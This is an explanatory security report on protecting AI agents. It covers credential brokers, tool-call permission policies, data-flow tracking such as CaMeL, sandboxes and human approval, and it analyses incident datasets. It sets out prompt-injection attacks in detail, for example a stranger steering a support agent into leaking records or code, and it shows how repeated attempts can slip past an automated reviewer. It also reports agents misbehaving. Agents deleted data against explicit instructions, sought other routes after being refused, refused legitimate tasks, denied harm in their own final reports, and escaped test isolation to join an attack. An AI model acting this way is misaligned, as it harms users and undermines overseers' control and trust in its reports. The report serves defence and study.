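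The broker also doesn't need to store a permanent key for any service that accepts workload identity. A broker can be much simpler than a gateway like LiteLLM. The attacker that Microsoft investigated probably got in through LiteLLM's feature for testing tool connections. Like a gateway, a broker still needs to be updated promptly and kept on a private network. For a company with one agent and two credentials, running a broker may be more trouble than it's worth.

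### What if the agent has been deceived?

A broker will carry out a deceived agent's request if the request meets the broker's rules. Hartman describes a prompt injection that takes control of an agent holding a 60-second token for reading cloud performance data. He argues that the attacker can't reach the agent's database or messaging accounts because the tokens for them don't exist yet. But the attacker can have the agent request those tokens, and the broker may approve the requests automatically if the agent often makes them as part of its job.

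The same applies to the other ways of proving identity:

| What the agent uses | If a thief copies it from a log | If an attacker controls the agent's machine | If a stranger's email deceives the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day API key | It works for up to 90 days | The attacker can copy it and leave | The request succeeds |
| 15-minute bearer token | It works for up to 15 minutes | The attacker can get new tokens while they stay | The request succeeds |
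| 15-minute token tied to a key | It doesn't work without the private key | The attacker can use the private key while they stay | The request succeeds |
| Dummy key and broker | It doesn't work if the broker checks the caller | The attacker can send requests through the broker while they stay | The request succeeds if it meets the broker's rules |

Suppose a stranger emails the support agent and persuades it to send him another customer's record. The agent asks the broker for permission to read a record and then to send an email. It makes the same two requests whenever it helps a real customer, so the broker will probably approve both.

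## How can permission checks limit an agent that has been deceived?

Software can check each tool call before running it and refuse any that the task doesn't need. A deceived agent's credentials are genuine, so checking them isn't enough. A permission check also covers each call's arguments, such as whose record the agent is trying to open and where an email is going.

The check has to run outside the model, in the software that receives the tool call. That software can apply a rule such as "send email only to the person who wrote in" the same way every time, whatever text the model has read. If the rule is only in the model's prompt, the model may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway,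 and didn't stop when she told it to.

### A policy for the support agent

The software company could start with the policy below. "The sender" means the address the mail software recorded before the model read the message.

| Tool call | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| Look up a customer | The address in the call is the sender's |
| Search the code or read public issues | Always |
| Send an email | The sender is the only recipient |
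| Post a public comment | An engineer has approved the exact text |
| Anything else | Never |

Suppose a customer called Maria writes that the program crashes when she exports a report. The agent looks up her record, searches the code for the fault and replies to her. The policy allows all three calls.

A stranger called Sam wants Maria's record. He can put his instructions in an email of his own, or in a public issue that the agent might read while helping Maria.

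| Where Sam puts the instructions | What the deceived agent tries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| His own email | Look up Maria's record | Blocked, because Sam is the sender |
| His own email | Search the mailbox for Maria's messages | Blocked, because no rule allows it |
| A public issue | Look up Maria's record | Allowed, because Maria is the sender |
| A public issue | Email the record to Sam | Blocked, because Sam isn't the sender |

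Sam could also forge Maria's address on his email, but the reply would go to Maria. Honest customers who write from a new address have to wait for an employee.

One of the agent's leak paths is still open. Sam can email the agent that his exports fail too, and ask it to paste the code that checks licence keys so that his own developer can look for the fault. The agent searches the code and replies to the sender, just as it did for Maria. The permission checks allow both calls, and the company's private code leaves in the reply. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the same difficulty for people who approve agents' actions, since the action they are looking at may not contain the information they need. A filter that searches replies for code would help a little, but it would miss a detailed description of the code in plain English.

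### Rules written for each task

The company can write one policy for the support agent because its tasks are similar. A personal assistant might book a flight and then pay a bill, so a single policy covering both tasks would allow more than either one needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each task, and ordinary software then enforces that policy. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers.

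The task may also change once the agent starts work. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice has emailed.

1. The model that writes the policy sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It allows one action, which is to search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post messages.
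3. The agent finds the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule so that messages can go only to that person.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this deceives the policy-writing model too, it proposes a rule that allows outgoing email.

Before any new policy takes effect, a solver compares it with the old one. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Here it looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

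A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one. Step 3 passes this test. Steps 2 and 4 both fail it, so they need approval.

The solver can't distinguish the legitimate change in step 2 from the malicious one in step 4, because both add permissions and come from an email, so someone still has to decide whether to allow each one. Such decisions may not be needed often, since only 6% of the policy updates in the tests added permissions.

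Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the results of tool calls. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

These tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every new permission. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates mainly show that the model wrote good policies. Even when the first policy stayed fixed throughout the task, only 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies and every added permission, none succeeded.

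The main results come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the 39.9% is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed today. The results also leave out the kind of attack that Sam used to get the code. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't stop attacks that need only the permissions the task itself needs, and they removed two such attacks from AgentDojo, both of which steered the agent towards a different but genuine hotel.

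When Progent blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent with a suggestion to try other tools or arguments. This helps with legitimate tasks, but a deceived agent gets the same advice. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, agents looked for another route after a refusal. Some stayed within their permissions but still did more than the task required. Blocking every call that no rule allows leaves fewer routes for an agent to try after a refusal.

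### Rules learned from normal behaviour

A company can also derive a policy from what its agent normally does. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) records an agent during a trial period and turns the records into rules. The rules cover the order of tool calls, the form of each argument, and properties such as time of day and input length. For example, one research agent could read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, and only after listing the files in the directory.

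The researchers tested this on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, they learned the rules from 60 honest requests, then tried 40 more honest requests and 10 bad ones. The rules blocked 18 of the 20 bad requests. They also blocked 8 of the 80 honest ones, half of them because the input was unusually long or the agent unusually slow. Another 6 honest requests failed because the model made mistakes such as inventing file names, so 66 of the 80 succeeded.

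With only 20 bad requests, two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 1% and 32%. The paper doesn't report how many of the bad requests would have succeeded without the rules. Some were easy to spot, such as one that had an email address with two @ signs and another that told the IT agent to list every user on the network.

Learned rules can contain errors that are easy to overlook. Abaev and colleagues say the file rule they published for the research agent limits it to text files in two folders. But the rule's pattern has a third option that matches any path with no spaces that ends in `.txt`. As printed, the rule allows text files in any folder beneath the agent's starting point.

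This approach would probably do little to protect Maria's record. Customers write to the support agent from many addresses, so any pattern learned from its normal emails would have to accept Sam's address too. The company needs a rule that compares the recipient with the sender of the current message, but AgentGuardian's patterns describe each argument separately. The method also relies on nobody attacking the agent during the trial period, since the rules would treat any attack from that period as normal.

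### Tracking where data came from

To stop Sam from getting the private code, the software has to know that the text of the reply came from that code. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, keeps track of this. It also separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the method, which would work like this for the support agent:

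1. A planning model sees the company's instructions and the list of tools, but not the customer's email. It writes a short program: look up the sender, search the code, draft a reply and send it to the sender.
2. A second model reads the email and the search results and drafts the reply. It has no tools, so an injected instruction can change what it writes but can't add a step to the program.
3. The software that runs the program labels every piece of data with its source and with the people who may read it. The draft inherits the restrictions on everything that went into it.
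4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. Only employees may read the private code, so a reply based on it can't go to Sam.

The same check also blocks the honest reply to Maria, "This is a known fault, and we are working on it", because that reply depends on the private code too. The company could make an exception that lets the second model report one of three fixed answers: known fault, new fault or unclear. A choice between three answers carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so Sam couldn't use it to copy out the code at any useful speed. But Maria would get a less helpful reply. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that systems that track data often relax their own guarantees to stay usable, and reviewers need to examine those exceptions most closely.

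#### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models and found a gap when one agent passes work to another. The first agent may include text from a website or database in its message, and the second treats the whole message as trusted instructions. In one test where every agent was running CaMeL, an instruction hidden in a database reached a notification agent this way, and that agent emailed job applicants' details to an outside address.

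The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, so the second agent's planning model never receives the data. They tested both versions on a form of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They ran each model on 949 attacks and 97 benign tasks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With CaMeL | Honest tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
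|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |

Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack. The researchers set no rules about where data could go, so these results measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused many legitimate tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% with no defence and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

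GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without help, so CaMeL made it no safer on this benchmark and reduced the share of tasks it completed by 13 to 21 percentage points. But these were fixed attacks, which are much easier to resist than persistent attackers like those in Google DeepMind's tests. A fixed plan should still help against persistent attackers, because it doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist them.

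Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the loss in task success tends to shrink as models improve. Their second benchmark, on industrial maintenance, gives mixed support for this. Multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's success rate from 87.5% to 79.5%, but it reduced Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%.

Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write its plan before seeing any data. Suppose Maria's email contains two unrelated questions, or the search shows that the fault is in another product. An ordinary agent would add a step, but CaMeL can only follow the steps it planned. The company could let the planning model read the email and write a new plan, but then Sam's email could influence the plan too. Kim and colleagues describe the same trade-off for agents in general, saying that a more flexible workflow makes an agent easier for an attacker to redirect.

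A fixed plan doesn't remove all of an attacker's influence. If the plan has one action for billing questions and another for faults, the text of an email can still determine which one the agent takes. CaMeL's software also doesn't track some indirect links between pieces of data, so a value can keep a trusted label when it shouldn't.

#### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL checks each call when the agent is about to make it, which may be halfway through a long task. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a map of every path the agent could take and searches for any that break a rule. It can therefore enforce rules about order, such as "never post a comment before an engineer has approved it" or "always close a ticket that you open".

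If CaMeLoT finds a path that breaks a rule, it sends a description of the path to the planning model, which can repair the plan before the agent acts. This avoids wasted steps, some of which the agent may be unable to undo. But CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Rules about arguments are much less useful when the tool is a command line. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file. A sandbox limits a command's effects by restricting which files it can open and which network addresses it can contact.

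In Goel's README attack, a sandbox could have prevented the commands from reading the API keys. A limit on which network addresses the commands could contact would have stopped them from sending the keys directly to the attacker.

A sandbox also reduces how often an agent has to ask for permission, because commands that can't do much harm don't need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. This figure measures convenience rather than how many attacks the sandbox stops, which depends on how well it is configured. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs its own configuration.

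Data can still leak through an approved network address. The support agent has to contact the mail service, and a network limit can't distinguish an email to Maria from an email to Sam. For an agent that sends email and runs commands, the company therefore needs both rules about email recipients and a sandbox for the commands.

### Do people read what they approve?

Most commercial agents ask the user before taking a risky action. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

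Better evidence comes from an experiment the company ran with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time if they had already seen 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, caught 89%.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and an earlier test of auto mode was less favourable. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that auto mode missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, while blocking 0.4% of ordinary traffic. At release, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that auto mode might allow risky actions if the user's intent was unclear, and recommended running it in an isolated environment.

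An attacker can also try repeatedly to get past an automated reviewer. If the reviewer catches each dangerous command with probability 0.89, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 69%. The real figure could be much lower, because a reviewer that catches one version of a command will probably catch similar ones. Auto mode also asks the user after repeated blocks. But repeated attempts don't improve an attacker's chance of getting past a rule that forbids email to anyone except the sender.

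People would probably review agents' actions better if prompts were fewer and clearer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

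*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests prompts that tie the user's approval to an action's effect, such as paying a specific amount to a specific person. With simulated users, the agent completed all 97 honest AgentDojo tasks and asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per task. The choice of questions matters as much as their number. In a simulation that assumed users become less careful with each prompt, a policy that asked only about amounts and new payees let attacks succeed in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions it never asked about.

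The support agent's policy requires an engineer's review only for public comments. If there are five a day, the engineer can read each one and check whether it reveals private code.

### Who should write the policy?

Yan tested whether users, who know what they want, are the best people to set the rules. In the study, 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

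The group that set rules did worst, letting through 148 of 245 unwanted actions, or about 60%, compared with about 40% for the people who approved each action and 46% for those with an automated reviewer. Most of these failures came from people's approvals rather than from the rules themselves. Participants chose "ask me" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions when asked.

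The people who approved each action did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they had only 18 prompts to read and nobody had disguised the unwanted actions as routine commands. Yan's agent also went too far with no attacker involved, so the results may not apply to prompt injection.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses Progent among other systems, warns that policies written by hand are error-prone. When a language model updates the policy instead, the defence depends partly on that model ignoring malicious text. Progent's solver reduces this risk only if somebody reviews the permissions it flags.

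Progent also lets an organisation combine the two approaches. Administrators write a few permanent rules, and a model writes the rest for each task. The permanent rules take precedence, so a deceived model can't allow anything they forbid. Commercial products offer less control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five of them, finds that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely influence.

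The company's engineers should probably write the support agent's whole policy and test it on old emails before using it. They also have to decide what the agent does when a task needs permissions the policy doesn't grant. If Maria's complaint turns into a request to merge two accounts, the agent could ask for wider permissions and continue. But by then it would have read text from outside the company, and an email from Sam could lead it to ask for the same permissions. It would be safer for the agent to stop and pass the conversation to an employee, who can confirm that Maria owns both accounts, although Maria would then wait longer for an answer.

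## Are permissions, identity and tool access the main point of failure?

Agents act through tools that need access, so access plays a part in almost every agent failure. Knowing this does little to help a company decide what to fix. The claim that access is the main point of failure is useful only if it means something narrower: that failures most often start with access, that access failures cause the greatest losses, or that access is the best place to intervene. The evidence is weak for the first, incomplete for the second and fairly good for the third.

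### The most common way in

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the leading models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", while the software around them, such as connectors and skill files, can be vulnerable. Attackers apparently hadn't found a reliable way past the models' own safeguards. That judgment doesn't rule out prompt injection, which persistent attackers often achieved in Google DeepMind's tests.

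Google's examples are poisoned software packages and OpenClaw agent skills with hidden code. In both, the attacker gets in because somebody installs untrustworthy software, not because of faulty permissions. Most of the gateway break-ins also began with ordinary software flaws, although some were broken login checks, which could fairly count as identity failures. Google sells models, so it has an interest in finding them resilient.

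A dataset that classifies incidents by cause is a better test. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. AI models assigned each incident one root cause.

| Root cause | What the agent did | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
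|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text from an outsider, as in prompt injection | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a serious action that a human process would have limited or confirmed | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Went beyond the scope of its task | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 7 |
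| All others | Used a malicious tool, stated false facts and so on | 30 | 9 |

Prompt injection leads the full list because researchers often demonstrate it. It accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks they showed on real products, but only 2 of the 72 cases of real-world harm. Of those 72 cases, 62 involved no attacker and therefore had no point of entry.

Unchecked authority is the closest of these causes to a permission failure, and it accounts for 21 of the 72, or 29%. If wrong targets count too, the share rises to 44 of 72, or 61%. Arguably they should, because an agent without the password to the live database can't delete it by mistake. But Wang and colleagues chose the cause closest to the agent's decision, so they put an agent that deleted the wrong database under "wrong target", however broad its credentials were.

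A single root-cause label can hide other causes of an incident. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission, the development work shared a database with the live site, and the agent had the credentials to delete it. When another AI model labelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same root cause for 55 of them. The totals for wrong targets and unchecked authority differ by only two incidents, far fewer than the 17 that were labelled differently.

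The dataset also leaves out most key thefts and gateway break-ins, because those incidents didn't involve a choice by an agent. It therefore can't show whether attackers more often deceive agents, steal credentials or take over middleware.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 487 records from 2022 to September 2026 that include attacks on AI systems. In 81 of them, an agent built on generative AI acted and somebody suffered real harm. Of these, 44 were attacks and 34 were failures without an attacker. Attackers were therefore involved in more than half of the harmful cases, compared with 10 of 72 in Wang and colleagues' dataset. Part of the difference is probably because the registry includes criminals who run their own agents, whereas Wang and colleagues exclude agents with malicious owners.

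The registry can't settle the claim about permissions either, because its field for the tools an agent could use is marked "unknown" in all 487 records.

### Entry point or cause of damage?

The poisoned LiteLLM packages of March 2026 show how much the answer depends on what the person classifying an incident records. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the criminals behind the packages stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the machines where developers built their software, then made money from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups.

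| What the coder records | Result |
|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | Poisoned software |
| What let them do the damage | Stolen credentials |
| What an agent decided | Nothing, so the case may not count as an agent incident |

Going back a step could change the first answer, since the group may have used a stolen publishing credential to poison the packages.

The theft required both the malicious package and the keys. If the build machines had held only credentials that expired within minutes, the thieves would have had much less to sell. The facts of the case don't show that either one was the real cause, but a company that used LiteLLM could more easily change the credentials on its own machines than improve the security of LiteLLM's developers.

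### Three ways to classify the same failures

OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of software risks, published a top ten for applications that use agents. Two surveys from 2026 divide the same ground differently. By their definitions, four common failures would probably fall into these categories:

| Failure | OWASP | Kim and colleagues | Dehghantanha |
|---|---|---|---|
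| A hostile email makes an assistant leak data | Agent goal hijack | Unsafe data flow that leads to a privacy leak | Prompt-level attack |
| An attacker exploits an agent's over-broad cloud token | Identity and privilege abuse | Unauthorised action | Attack on a cloud service, with the broad token as a precondition |
| An agent installs a poisoned package | Supply chain vulnerability | Malicious data injection | Supply chain attack |
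| An agent wipes the wrong database with no attacker | Tool misuse | Model mistake that corrupts data | No category, since the scheme covers attacks |

The categories overlap even within one list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives excessive privilege as one cause of tool misuse, so a permission failure may be classified there instead of under "identity and privilege abuse". OWASP uses an exploit of GitHub's MCP server as its example of a supply chain vulnerability, while Wang and colleagues classify the same kind of exploit as prompt injection. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) puts prompt injection under tool misuse and the confused deputy under access control, although a successful injection usually involves both.

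The incident registry allows several OWASP codes per record. Its 451 records within the OWASP list's scope carry 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. Counting every record with the identity code makes identity look more important than counting only the records where that code comes first.

In Kim and colleagues' more useful scheme, the outside data, memory and tools that an agent uses determine how many openings an attacker has, while access to sensitive data and the power to act mainly determine how bad the result is. In their table of defences, identity and access controls likewise reduce leaks, unauthorised actions and wasted resources, but don't stop a model from following the wrong instructions. On this view, permissions affect how much damage an attack does more than how it starts.

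### The greatest loss

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post on the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blog, David C similarly writes that the impact of prompt injection can be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. If a support agent can't open the customer database, an attacker can't trick it into leaking the database.

But access can set the maximum loss without being a fault itself. The support agent needs customer records to do its job. If an attacker gets it to misuse a required lookup, the loss depends on its access even though nobody granted too much.

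The largest published bills come from stolen credentials, with several companies reporting charges of nearly $1 million. Mistakes can also be expensive. In one of Wang and colleagues' incidents, an agent transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Lost data was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of their 72 real-world cases, and its cost is hard to estimate.

Nobody can yet total the financial losses. Kumar and colleagues found too little information on them to analyse, and their registry records each campaign once, however many victims it had. Suppose nine agents each delete data worth $10,000 and one stolen key costs its owner $1 million. The stolen key would account for 10% of the incidents but 92% of the losses. A ranking by number of incidents could therefore be almost the reverse of a ranking by cost.

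### The best place to intervene

Prompt injection is a weakness of the model, but David C doubts that better models will be enough to fix it. Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a form could run as a command. Developers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation, so he calls them "inherently confusable" and recommends fixed limits on what the system can do.

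He likes a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the support agent could do only what the company would let a stranger do while it reads that stranger's email. A weakness in the model can therefore be a good reason to work on permissions.

Wang and colleagues provide some experimental evidence from 96 incidents, which they rebuilt as 108 offline tests. Nearly all the tests had a matching control without the hazard that the original report blamed. In the Replit test, for example, running the project's test suite wipes the live database, while in the control it affects only a temporary one. Five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the hazardous sessions and at most 1% of the controls.

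Differences between the tests explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%, so the agent's surroundings mattered far more than which of these models it used. This gap is partly due to the choice of tests, some of which were much harder than others. Newer models may also do better, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 tests it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

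The researchers also tried defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some, they then changed the test to get around the defence. These are the combined results for the five models:

| Defence | Sessions with harm | After the test adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
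| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Controls outside the model worked better than instructions given to the model, but simple checks were easy to get around. One check blocked a list of addresses, so the researchers moved the data to an address not on the list. The details of a check can matter a great deal. In one test, an MCP tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a code calculated from the tool's description, because that code changes whenever the description does.

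The perfect score for confirmation overstates how well it works with real users, because the simulated user approved only what the task required, whereas most of Anthropic's human testers missed a disguised dangerous command. Confirmation also interfered with legitimate tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence, though the two sets of tasks weren't the same.

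Better information can also help. When each tool result carried a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, though the other four models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. With a neutral note of the same length, the five models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. But somebody has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and a company that knows its tests will wipe the live database could give those tests a separate database.

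A large incident in July 2026 supports the same conclusion. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in supposedly isolated environments. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang and colleagues reproduced the first step with smaller groups in which half of the agents lacked a key they needed. Even when agents were told not to message each other, 39 of the 50 without a key posted on the board. When the configuration file listed a read-only service instead of the board, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. Wang and colleagues advise keeping shared services out of such tests.

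*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives more general support. It reports that the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The agency warns that AI can find "a forgotten key or an unprotected API" in minutes. It was describing attacks that criminals carry out with agents, not failures of the victims' own agents. Its advice is a good reason to protect credentials, but provides little evidence of how often an organisation's own agents fail because of them.

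### What the incident counts leave out

Wang and colleagues found 63 incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, a monthly rate about 2.6 times as high. No dataset records how much work agents do without incident, so the rate per task is unknown. If agents did three times as much work per month in 2026, incidents per task fell slightly.

Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. A company soon discovers that its database is gone, but if a stranger's email gets an agent to send out one customer's record, the log shows a routine lookup and message. Prompt injection may therefore cause a much larger share of harmful incidents than 2 in 72. Stolen credentials can go unnoticed for a similar reason, as METR's did for three weeks.

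The sources skew the counts too. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 205 come from GitHub, where software developers report problems, so coding agents are bound to appear often. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 24% of the records where a generative agent acted involve real harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

Even well-known reports of agent incidents can be wrong about the cause. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 records they first collected. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Agents' own reports are also unreliable. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts,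 finds that no standard exists for reporting security incidents that involve agents.

Many of the people interpreting this evidence sell products meant to fix the problem. Astrix, which sells identity security, says in *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* that OWASP's list "places identity at the center" because three of the top four risks concern identities, tools and delegated trust. The count supports that claim only if tool misuse and poisoned components are identity problems. Auth0, which sells login software, draws a similar conclusion from the list in *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026). Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, but they disclose this and warn readers not to use their counts to estimate how common failures are.

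Research papers can have the same problem when they propose a product or system. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents an authorisation system, cites a survey in which 88% of organisations had a "confirmed or suspected" security incident involving an agent. That figure combines real break-ins with false alarms and doesn't identify the causes of the incidents. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a new way for agents to log in, analyses five incidents and finds exposed secrets and over-broad access. But it included only incidents involving coding agents or developer credentials, so the result can't show how common credential failures are.

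*Agent Authenticator* also cites a broader count of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which about 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. This is better evidence that weak credentials are widespread, because nobody picked the servers for having them, but it doesn't show how many of those servers attackers have used.
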